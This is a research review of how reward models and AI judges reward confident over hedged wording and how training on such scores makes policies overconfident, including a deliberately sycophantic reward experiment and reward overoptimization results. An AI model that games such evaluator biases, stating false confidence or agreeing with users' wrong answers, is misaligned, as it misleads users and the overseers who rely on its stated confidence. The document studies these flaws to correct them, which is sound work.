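Suppose a reader gains one point by relying on a correct answer and loses one by relying on a wrong answer. Plain wording is then better than hedging only when the answer's probability of being correct is above 50%. If relying on a wrong answer lost three points instead, the threshold would be 75%. A fair evaluator would therefore penalize hedging less as the answer becomes more doubtful, and reward it below the threshold.

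An evaluator is faulty if it scores a wrong answer lower when the answer is hedged, or if it scores a hedged right answer below an unhedged wrong one. Preferring the unhedged version of a right answer is not a fault, however strong the preference.

Developers may also penalise hedging to stop a policy from hedging everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, allows each caption a number of hedges that grows with its length. Each extra hedge multiplies the reward by e^(−0.1), so a caption with one extra hedge keeps 90% of its reward and one with five keeps 61%. This discourages blanket hedging, but an extra hedge reduces the reward by the same share whether the hedged detail is wrong or correct.

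The experiment also suggests that overconfident wording does more lasting harm than underconfident wording. Participants played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether the reply was right. When hedges appeared only on wrong answers and emphatic phrases only on right ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. A second group saw five wrong answers with emphatic wording in the first 20 rounds. This group made the right choice 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, when the wording was reliable again. A third group saw five right answers with hedges instead, and its accuracy recovered from 66% to 98%.

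### The same response with a different confidence score

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* describes a test in which only the stated confidence changes. The researchers took chosen and rejected responses from RewardBench and added an instruction to state confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They made two copies of each response, one ending with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. A fair evaluator would usually prefer the copy with the high score when the response was a chosen one and the copy with the low score when it was a rejected one.

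The reward models consistently preferred a high confidence score to a low one, on both chosen and rejected responses. They included ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, and a Tulu 2 model trained with DPO, whose probabilities imply a reward for each response. When the researchers put a low score on the chosen response and a high score on the rejected one, both models picked the rejected response much more often than without scores.

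Labellers probably did not teach this preference directly, since preference datasets generally lack prompts that ask for a confidence score. The reward models may have extended a preference for confident wording to numbers, or treated a high number as a good rating. Fein and colleagues found that some reward models favour particular numbers, so they used the words "low", "medium" and "high" instead. They checked whether a reward model preferred higher confidence on questions where it had ranked the right answer first. The rank correlation ranged from 0.00 for the OpenAssistant model to 0.35 for the best of four newer ones, so the newer models' preferences depended only weakly on correctness.

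### Right and wrong answers, with and without hedges

The main hedging test by Fein and colleagues uses the same ranking as the table of user points: plain right answers first, then hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and plain wrong answers. They compared five reward models on four benchmarks covering mathematics, exam subjects, general knowledge and mixed reasoning tasks. The results below are averages across the benchmarks.

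| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer has a hedge | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong one | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9 points | 40% | 34% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 31 points | 28% | 5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23 points | 53% | 13% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 23 points | 52% | 26% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27 points | 46% | 5% |

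On average, hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points. The OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell least, but it was already close to chance when neither answer was hedged. The table shows both faults: hedged right answers often scored lower than unhedged wrong ones, and all five reward models usually scored a wrong answer lower when it was hedged.

The researchers also split the questions by whether the reward model ranked the right answer first when neither answer was hedged. When it did, the four newer models preferred the plain version of the right answer to the hedged version 95% to 99% of the time, which could be a fair penalty for hedging. When the reward model ranked the wrong answer first, its scores gave less reason to favour a confident statement of the right one. The newer models still preferred the plain version 74% to 94% of the time, so the penalty depended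 far too little on whether they had ranked the right answer first.

### Removing the hedging direction

To reduce the penalty, Fein and colleagues changed the reward models' activations without retraining them. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, h, from which its last layer computes the score. The researchers averaged h over hedged answers and over otherwise identical plain answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the hedging direction p. They then removed the part of h that lies along this direction:

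h_new = h − (p · h) p

If the last layer is linear, with weights w, the score changes from r to

r_new = r − (p · h)(w · p)

Here p · h measures how strongly the response registers as hedged, and w · p is how much the score changes per unit of p · h. On the examples used to find p, this correction gives hedged and plain answers exactly the same average score. Any remaining preference between the two wordings must come from differences between individual answers.

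The table shows how often each reward model preferred the plain version of a right answer, before and after the change.

| Reward model | Had ranked the right answer first: before | After | Had ranked a wrong answer first: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 70% | 59% | 54% | 40% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 99% | 63% | 91% | 39% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 97% | 68% | 92% | 48% |
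| AllenAI Llama 8B | 95% | 72% | 74% | 33% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 98% | 65% | 94% | 39% |

After the change, the reward models usually scored plain wording higher when they had ranked the right answer first, and hedged wording higher when they had not. The accuracy lost by hedging a right answer fell to almost nothing, and four of the five models now scored hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones. But the change also removed some of the fair penalty for hedging a right answer, which is much less useful than stating it plainly. When the reward model had ranked the right answer first, the plain version now scored higher only 59% to 72% of the time.

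Preferences about stated confidence were harder to separate from useful information. Removing the directions for "low", "medium" and "high" raised the correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork Qwen 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork Llama 8B. Removing only half of each component left the correlation in Skywork Llama 8B unchanged at 0.35.

Removing the hedging direction left the reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench2 at 70.1%, so it did not make them worse at ranking ordinary responses. When the original and modified models disagreed on which response was better, GPT-5.1 rated the modified models' choices as expressing more uncertainty, so the effect extends beyond the wording used to find the direction.

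Removing the direction also shrank the scores. In one Skywork model, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses fell from 20.2 to 5.2 points. Smaller scores act like a larger β, which could by itself make a policy less overconfident, so a fair training experiment would have to adjust β too. Fein and colleagues trained no policies, so they did not test whether removing the direction would make a policy hedge more, or hedge on the right answers.

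### AI judges

The EMBER benchmark tests AI judges in two ways. In one, the judge sees a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decides whether the model's answer is right. In the other, the judge chooses between a right response and a wrong one. GPT-4o added hedges or emphatic phrases to the responses without changing their content, and people checked the edits. In the table, the answers judged on their own come from GPT-4.

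| Judge | Right answers accepted: plain | Emphatic | Hedged | Right response chosen: both plain | Only the right one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 90% | 48% | 77% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95% | 94% | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 78% | 77% | 77% | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 87% | 89% | 93% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 74% | 93% | 88% |

The judge only had to compare each single answer with the reference, so usefulness can't justify the penalty for hedging. Some judges may have treated openings such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" as refusals. GPT-4 Turbo accepted hedged answers slightly more often than plain ones, but like the other four judges, it chose the right response less often when only that response was hedged.

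In the most striking result from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Llama 3 70B preferred a stronger model's responses over a weaker model's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's responses. This result is harder to interpret because both responses to a prompt could be right, in which case preferring the plain one is reasonable. The drop shows how much hedges affect the judge, but not how much of that effect is unfair.

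In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), AI judges scored job interview answers, a task with no answer key. Hedged answers averaged 2.61 and confident ones 3.28. Every judge scored hedged answers lower, though by different amounts.

More recent judges resist confident wording fairly well when the facts are clear. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with the wrong answers worded assertively and the right ones hesitantly. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. A warning about confident phrasing raised Gemma's accuracy to 96.4% and gpt-oss's to 96.0%, which suggests that wording caused some of their errors. Other errors may have had nothing to do with wording, since there is no baseline with unmodified answers.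 The judges did much worse when the wrong answers included invented citations, with accuracy of 79% for Claude, 71% for gpt-oss and 51% for Gemma.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses an honesty rubric that has an AI judge directly assess whether a response's confidence matches its correctness, and treat a response that expresses no uncertainty as confident. Participants in the reliance experiment treated plain statements the same way.

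Such a rubric works only if the judge can detect when a claim is too strong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only a claim's style, while others changed whether the evidence supported it, according to human annotators. At comparable settings, the judges correctly kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered. All seven were worse at detecting claims made more certain, for example by removing a hedge, than claims broadened to cover more cases, by an average of 12 percentage points. A judge with this weakness will often give a policy's answer the same score with or without a hedge that the evidence calls for.

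## Experiments that change the evaluator and retrain the policy

Training with a reward model that gives hedged answers lower scores may not make the policy hedge less. The KL penalty may keep the policy close to its original wording, or few of the training prompts may call for expressing doubt. To test whether the evaluator affects hedging, researchers have to train at least two policies in the same way, changing only one property of the evaluator, and repeat each run to measure how much the results vary by chance.

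Changing only one property of the evaluator can be difficult. For example, retraining a reward model to remove its bias toward high confidence may also shrink its scores, which has the same effect as raising β.

### Recalibrating a reward model

The most direct test comes from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, which also showed that reward models prefer responses that state high confidence, whether or not the responses are good. The researchers started from versions of Llama3 8B and Mistral 7B that had gone through SFT but not RLHF. They trained each model in four ways, using 20,480 prompts and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

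| Version | Prompts that ask for confidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | none | original reward model |
| PPO† | a quarter of single-turn prompts | original reward model |
| PPO-M | a quarter of single-turn prompts | recalibrated reward model |
| PPO-C | a quarter of single-turn prompts | original reward model, with a corrected calculation |

To recalibrate the reward model, the researchers took preference pairs and made a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each response, as in their test of reward models. They then fine-tuned the existing reward model to lower this loss:

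loss = −log σ( r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low) ) − log σ( r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high) )

The first term falls when high confidence raises the score of a chosen response, and the second falls when low confidence raises the score of a rejected one. Neither term compares the chosen response with the rejected one, so the reward model has to retain the ability to compare them that it learned in earlier training.

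If responses of a certain kind are chosen in a share p of their pairs, the loss is lowest when high confidence scores ln(p/(1 − p)) points more than low confidence on those responses. This difference is positive when p is above 50% and negative when it is below, so a well-fitted reward model would favour high confidence only on responses that labellers usually choose. The method needs no answer key, but it ties confidence to the labellers' preferences rather than to the truth, and a wrong answer can still be the better of two responses.

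The fine-tuning changed the Llama reward model roughly as intended. Before fine-tuning, the model scored high confidence above low on 97% of the chosen responses in RewardBench and 94% of the rejected ones. Afterward, these shares fell to 64% and 38%. On responses without confidence scores, the model ranked the chosen one first in 83% of pairs before fine-tuning and 82% after.

### How the retrained policies changed

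The researchers asked each policy to answer questions from six datasets and state its confidence from 0 to 10. The table shows Llama3 8B's ECE when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

| Questions | Starting model | Ordinary PPO | PPO† | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| School science | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
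| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

Ordinary PPO lowered ECE for Llama3 8B on four of the six datasets, and on five when the model reasoned before answering, contrary to the paper's summary that ordinary PPO made calibration worse. The summary fits Mistral 7B better. Its ECE for direct answers rose on five datasets, but by less than 0.02 each time.

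Higher accuracy probably explains the improvement in Llama3 8B. If a policy is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives the average confidence. If the policy is underconfident at some levels, the sum is an upper limit. By this estimate, ordinary PPO raised Llama3 8B's confidence slightly on all six datasets, but accuracy usually rose by more. The next table averages the direct-answer results over the six datasets.

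| Policy | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B: starting model | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.551 | 94% |
| Ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.545 | 95% |
| PPO† | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.506 | nearly 100% |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.556 | 92% |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.542 | 87% |
| Mistral 7B: starting model | 55.2% | 0.396 | 0.550 | 95% |
| Ordinary PPO | 55.7% | 0.401 | 0.540 | 96% |
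| PPO† | 55.4% | 0.412 | 0.536 | 97% |
| PPO-M | 55.7% | 0.327 | 0.516 | 88% |
| PPO-C | 55.1% | 0.353 | 0.539 | 90% |

Comparing PPO† with PPO-M gives the best evidence that the evaluator matters, because only the reward model differs. For Llama3 8B, the recalibrated reward model reduced ECE from 0.222 to 0.121 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.548 to 0.399 on TruthfulQA. ECE was lower under PPO-M in all 24 comparisons, which cover two models, six datasets, and answers with and without written reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed on average, so it can't explain the lower ECE.

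After recalibration, the policy's estimated confidence fell below its starting level in both models, from 94% to 92% in Llama3 8B and from 95% to 88% in Mistral 7B. Weaker training can't fully explain this drop, because if recalibration had only shrunk the reward model's scores, the policy should have stayed near its starting confidence.

Comparing ordinary PPO with PPO† suggests that the policy picks up the bias when it states confidence scores during training. Both used the same reward model, but only PPO† included prompts that asked for confidence. PPO can only reinforce differences among the responses that the policy writes. If the policy never states a confidence score during training, the reward model's preference for high scores can affect it only through related features such as assertive wording. When Llama3 8B stated its confidence during training, it learned to give the maximum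 almost every time. On grade-school mathematics and object counting, its ECE and accuracy add up to exactly 1 and its AUROC is 0.50, as they would if it had rated every answer 10 out of 10.

The effect required both a biased reward model and training prompts that exposed the policy to the bias. The confidence requests alone did not cause it, because confidence fell under PPO-M, which used the same requests.

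PPO† raised confidence much less in Mistral 7B than in Llama3 8B, perhaps because the training settings differed. The initial KL penalty coefficient, β, was 0.01 for Llama3 8B and 0.05 for Mistral 7B. If the reward model scores a response 0.1 points higher when its stated confidence is high, then at the KL-penalised optimum the odds of stating high confidence are multiplied by e^10, or about 22,000, when β is 0.01, but only by e^2, or about 7, when β is 0.05. Mistral 7B's learning rate was also a fifth of Llama3 8B's. The two policies also had different reward models, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered.

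### Lower confidence, but little better judgment

The recalibrated reward model mostly lowered the policy's confidence in all its answers. On TruthfulQA, the ordinary PPO policy tended to give a confidence score of 10, while the PPO-M policy tended to give 9. The paper reports that its methods consistently raised AUROC, but for Mistral 7B's direct answers, AUROC was lower under PPO-M than under PPO† on five of the six datasets, even though ECE fell on all six. In Llama3 8B, PPO-M raised average AUROC from 0.506 to 0.556, which only returned it to about the starting model's level.

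The benefit also depended on how the researchers fitted the reward model. In one test, they added the ordinary preference loss to the recalibration loss, so the reward model was still trained to rank chosen responses above rejected ones. The Llama3 8B policy trained with this reward model had an average ECE of 0.453, almost as high as the 0.459 under PPO†. The paper does not establish why, but the ordinary loss may have partly restored the preference for high confidence, or larger differences in quality scores may have outweighed the effect of recalibration.

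The main results also have no error bars, so small differences may be due to chance. The consistent drop in ECE across two models and six datasets is more convincing than any single figure. It shows that a reward model's preference about stated confidence can change the confidence a policy states. The researchers did not measure hedging in ordinary conversation, so this evidence does not extend to it.

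### Correcting the reward instead

PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its scores during training. It first removes the stated confidence from the response and scores what remains, giving r̂. It then adjusts this score according to whether it is above or below a running average, Δ:

reward = r̂ + w · (r̂ − Δ) · (s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence, rescaled from 0 to 1, and w, which was 2 in the main experiment, sets the size of the adjustment. After each batch, the new Δ is 90% of the old value plus 10% of the batch's average score.

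Suppose Δ is 2. A response that scores 3 earns 4 points with full confidence and 2 with none. A response that scores 1 earns 0 points with full confidence and 2 with none. Above-average responses therefore earn more points with high confidence, and below-average ones earn more with low confidence.

PPO-C gave the lowest average ECE for Llama3 8B. Larger adjustments also improved calibration more. When the researchers increased w from 0.5 to 1 and then 2, average ECE fell from 0.410 to 0.370 and then 0.334. This is further evidence that the reward caused the change in calibration.

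However, the formula does not reward a policy for stating an honest probability, such as 6 for a response with a 60% chance of being right. The reward changes linearly with s, so the policy earns the most by stating 10 when it expects an above-average score and 0 when it expects a below-average one. An above-average score also does not mean that an answer is right. Some prompts may receive high scores whatever the response, in which case PPO-C encourages high confidence even in wrong answers. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect under the KL-penalised objective, but it changes the reward for confidence under PPO-C.

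Combining PPO-M and PPO-C worked worse than either method alone, with an average ECE of 0.436 for Llama3 8B. The researchers suggest that the recalibrated reward model had learned to score responses that included confidence, so its scores may have become unreliable once PPO-C removed the confidence.

### The DPO version

DPO has no separate reward model to recalibrate, so the researchers added the two recalibration terms to its loss:

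loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) − w · [ log σ( r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low) ) + log σ( r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high) ) ]

The score r is now β · log(π/π_ref), so the loss directly trains the policy to state high confidence with chosen responses and low confidence with rejected ones. The researchers started from models already trained with DPO and compared this method with further ordinary DPO on the same preference pairs. The table averages results for direct answers over the same six datasets.

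| Model | Further ordinary DPO: ECE | AUROC | Calibrated DPO: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.325 | 0.541 | 0.264 | 0.609 |
| Llama3 8B | 0.488 | 0.538 | 0.329 | 0.579 |

Calibrated DPO lowered ECE in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was school science with Mistral 7B, where ECE rose from 0.015 to 0.097, although AUROC improved from 0.522 to 0.724. Unlike PPO-M, calibrated DPO improved average AUROC in both models, so stated confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

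One possible reason is that calibrated DPO trains the policy on contrasting confidence scores for the same response. PPO trains only on scores the policy generates, and these rarely contrast when the policy nearly always writes 9 or 10. However, the added terms in calibrated DPO use hard labels, so the loss sets no limit on how strongly the policy should favour high confidence with a chosen response.

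These methods had little effect on general ability. The table shows scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems.

| Training | Llama3 8B: MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B: MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.34 | 10.0 | 7.65 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary PPO | 8.00 | 14.6 | 7.84 | 10.5 |
| PPO-M | 8.05 | 14.1 | 7.95 | 9.9 |
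| PPO-C | 7.87 | 13.7 | 7.92 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary DPO | 7.67 | 15.9 | 7.83 | 13.4 |
| Calibrated DPO | 7.68 | 14.7 | 7.85 | 15.9 |

The Llama3 8B rows for DPO used a different starting model from the PPO rows, with scores of 6.44 and 3.1. PPO-M and PPO-C kept most of the gains from ordinary PPO. However, asking for confidence more often may reduce response quality. When the researchers raised the share of single-turn prompts with a confidence request from 25% to 100%, PPO-M's MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 7.74, with no consistent effect on calibration.

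### Rewarding agreement and certain-sounding words

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) deliberately made the reward worse. He gave Qwen3 8B trivia questions, each with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. The policy earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 point for disagreeing, and earned 0.2 points for doing neither. It could earn up to 0.5 more points for using words from a list that included "certainly" and "definitely". After 750 steps of GRPO, he measured the policy's token-probability confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

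| Model | Accuracy | ECE | 95% confidence interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 |
| After SFT on correct trivia answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 |
| After GRPO with the flawed reward | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 |

ECE rose by only 0.006 over the starting model. If the two models were equally well calibrated, a difference at least this large would appear by chance in about 38% of tests (p = 0.38). So the "collapse" in the title did not occur. Sahoo acknowledges the result is not statistically significant and estimates that detecting a difference this small would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions.

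The training may have been too short to change the policy much. Before training, Qwen3 8B corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled conversations, so it rarely produced the agreement that the reward was meant to reinforce. The loss was also still rising when training ended. Sahoo suggests training for longer, or fine-tuning the model directly on examples of agreement.

The reward could also misclassify corrections as agreement. It counted a response as agreeing if the response mentioned the planted answer and contained no word from a list of words that signal disagreement. A reply such as "Keanu Reeves is an actor, and the painter was Degas" could therefore earn a full point even though it corrects the planted answer. This would have weakened the pressure to agree with wrong answers.

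More importantly, the reward acted on the wording of conversations in which a user suggested an answer, while the test used the probabilities of the letters A to D on questions with no user opinion and no written reply. A policy could learn to write "certainly" in conversation without changing those probabilities. Because the experiment did not measure wording after training, it is weak evidence against the idea that rewarding confident wording produces confident wording. It is more relevant to whether such a reward also distorts token probabilities, and it found no clear effect on them.

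The control model was trained with SFT rather than GRPO, so even a significant difference between the two trained models could have come from the training method. Training the control with GRPO and a neutral reward would have made the comparison cleaner.

A correction fitted after training also gives no sign of lasting damage. Sahoo used 200 labelled questions to fit a formula that adjusts all four option probabilities together, then tested it on the other 800. The correction lowered the starting model's ECE from 0.101 to 0.060 and the GRPO model's from 0.107 to 0.042. Sahoo emphasises that the GRPO model remained slightly worse than the SFT model (0.037), but it was better than the starting model. All these differences are small for a test of this size.

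### Does a policy adopt the wording that earns more reward?

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) measured wording more directly. It trained a policy on moral dilemmas using GRPO with a self-generated reward, and compared its responses on the first and second passes through the same dilemmas. On the second pass, the responses explored the problem less and gave more categorical verdicts, in shorter sentences.

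The researchers also checked which text features earned higher rewards. Words expressing necessity, such as "must", had the strongest positive association with reward. Half of the features that changed reliably had a statistically significant association with reward, and 82% of these moved in the rewarded direction. Across all style features, the correlation between reward and change was 0.61.

This is evidence that rewarding certain wording makes the policy use it more, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison between evaluators would be. Some features, including bullet points, became more common even though the reward slightly disfavoured them. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so we can't tell from the results whether the more categorical policy was overconfident.

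*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained the same models with several rewards based on known answers, and the correctness-only reward produced the most overconfident policies. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this reward raised Qwen3 8B's average confidence from about 88% to over 98%.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an evaluator whose probabilities are too extreme. Researchers could test this by doubling every score while keeping β fixed, then measuring the policy's token probabilities and stated confidence. Bai and colleagues came close when they clamped an AI judge's labels, but they assessed the quality of the policy's responses rather than the policy's calibration.

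### A length penalty that increased confidence

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, changed a different property of the evaluator. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, and subtracted a penalty for long responses:

reward = r − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

The experiment used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four runs at each value and the other settings unchanged. With no penalty (λ = 0), stated confidence, AUROC and accuracy on trivia all stayed at the starting model's levels. Fein and colleagues had found that the same reward model strongly favours plain wording over hedged wording, but this preference did not raise the policy's stated confidence in this training.

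The null result resembles the small effect of ordinary PPO on Llama3 8B and Mistral 7B. In both cases, the reward model was biased, but the developers trained on general prompts without adding requests for confidence. The KL penalty and the length of training may also have limited the effect.

The length penalty did change the policy:

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
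| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change. The policy became more overconfident mainly because it got more trivia questions wrong without lowering its confidence to match. Its AUROC also fell, so its confidence became less useful for detecting those errors.

Lamparth and colleagues argue that the length penalty redirected the policy from one feature that the reward model scores highly, length, to another, confidence. Dropping hedges shortens a response, which reduces the penalty, and the reward model also scores the plainer text higher. But a length penalty could remove hedges even if the reward model scored hedged and unhedged text equally. Repeating the experiment with a reward model that does not penalise hedging would separate these explanations.

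They also show mathematically why tests of the evaluator alone can miss such side effects. Suppose each response has a length L, a confidence C and a quality Q, which follow a joint normal distribution with averages of zero under the reference model. An evaluator gives the score L + C + Q. At the KL-penalised optimum, the policy's average confidence is

( cov(L, C) + var(C) + cov(C, Q) ) / β

Here var is the variance of a feature and cov is the covariance of two features, which is positive when they tend to rise together. Removing L from the score removes the first term, so average confidence changes by −cov(L, C)/β. If the policy's longer responses tend to sound less confident, the covariance is negative and the correction raises average confidence. For example, with a covariance of −0.5 and β = 0.5, it rises by one unit. Similarly, average quality changes by −cov(L, Q)/β.

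These covariances describe the policy's responses during training, which may differ from the responses in the evaluator's test set. The researchers constructed four starting policies for which the same correction gives identical results on a fixed test set. After training, the correction improves quality for two of the policies and reduces it for the other two. In each of these pairs, it also shifts another unwanted feature in one policy but not the other. No test that uses only the fixed set of responses can distinguish these outcomes, even if the true quality of each response is known.

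This applies to Fein and colleagues' method for removing the hedging direction from reward models. Lamparth and colleagues tested the same kind of correction for length by using the corrected reward models to select responses in best-of-n sampling. The selected responses improved for four of the five reward models. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any correction with at least two starting policies and measuring changes in length, confidence and agreement with users. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none had measured the confidence of the responses that a policy produces under the corrected reward.

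## When the policy moves away from the data the evaluator knows

Calibration depends on both the model and the dataset. Suppose an evaluator gives every answer formatted as a list a 90% chance of being right, although only 40% of these answers are right, and is perfectly calibrated on all other answers. If lists make up 1% of a test set, they add 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the evaluator's ECE, which is easy to miss. If training then leads the policy to write half of its answers as lists, the ECE rises to 0.25, even though the evaluator would still give each answer the same score.

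Shifts of this size happen. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained an assistant with reward models fitted to human preferences. About 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, and lists were about as common among rejected responses as among preferred ones. After training, roughly half of the assistant's responses were lists.

### How selection favours overrated responses

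Training makes high-scoring responses more probable, so it does not move the policy at random. Suppose all of a policy's responses to a prompt deserve a score of 5, and the evaluator is equally likely to give each one a 4 or a 6, so its errors average zero. If developers draw several responses and keep the one with the highest score, the evaluator's error on that response is positive on average.

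| Responses drawn | Chance that the highest score is 6 | Average error of the selected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | +0.50 |
| 4 | 94% | +0.88 |
| 16 | over 99.99% | +1.00 |

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it reinforces the responses that scored 6. The scores in this example are also too spread out, which is a form of overconfidence. If the evaluator gave every response a 5, selection could not favor one response over another.

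Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula for scores that equal the true quality plus an independent error, when both follow a normal distribution:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) · var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

If quality and error vary equally, a response that scores four points above average is expected to be only two points better than average. Even so, expected quality always rises with the score. Independent errors of this kind make improvement look larger than it is, but they can't make the policy worse. The policy can get worse only if the evaluator's errors grow as the policy changes.

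### Quality falls while the score rises

Gao and colleagues showed that true quality eventually falls. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people and treated its score as the true quality. They used this model to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the labels. When they optimised a policy against a smaller reward model, true quality rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

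Two formulas fitted the change in true quality, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants (β is not the strength of the KL penalty). A larger α means faster improvement, and a larger β means the reward model's errors undo it sooner. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

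Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the study found no explicit formula for the effect of data. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve quality at the same distance from the starting policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO.

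The smaller reward models were miscalibrated because they were trained on hard labels, which left out the large model's uncertainty. Gao and colleagues corrected this after the experiments by rescaling the scores. Quality would have fallen just as much if they had rescaled them beforehand, because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. Fitting a temperature on familiar responses therefore does not prevent the decline.

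LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured the OpenAssistant reward model's calibration on unfamiliar text. They tested it on pairs of English summaries, then on the same pairs with the prompts, the summaries or both translated into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
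| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Unfamiliar responses did much more harm than unfamiliar prompts. When only the responses were translated, the reward model's accuracy fell by almost seven points, but its average confidence, estimated as before by adding accuracy and ECE, fell only from about 87% on the English pairs to 86%.

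The researchers also replaced, inserted and deleted random words in the responses. With a few changes per response, the reward model's accuracy dropped faster than its confidence. With many changes, its confidence dropped too, and it was better calibrated than on the original text. It was therefore most overconfident on responses that still looked fairly normal, which are probably the kind a policy produces after moderate training. But the study covers one reward model and one task, and training favours high-scoring responses, unlike translation or random editing.

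### Calibration measured during training

A good benchmark result is weak evidence of how an evaluator will behave in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains that during training the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs, which may be quite different from the outputs in the benchmark.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured calibration on those outputs. They trained Qwen3 1.7B on mathematics with GRPO. The reward was a larger model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. Before training, they calibrated this evaluator with a two-parameter correction fitted to 1,024 answers from four other language models, then left it unchanged. In another run, they used a judge built on the same underlying model, with the same correction procedure, but derived its confidence from next-token probabilities. An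 answer checker recorded whether each of the 25,600 answers in a run was right, without affecting the reward.

| Reward | ECE during training | AUROC | Average reward minus accuracy | Policy's accuracy on MATH-500 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated evaluator | 0.074 | 0.956 | −0.06 to −0.04 | 76.8% |
| Token-probability judge | 0.141 | 0.943 | −0.13 to −0.09 | 75.5% |
| Answer key | – | – | – | 76.9% |
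| Random | – | – | – | 72.8% |

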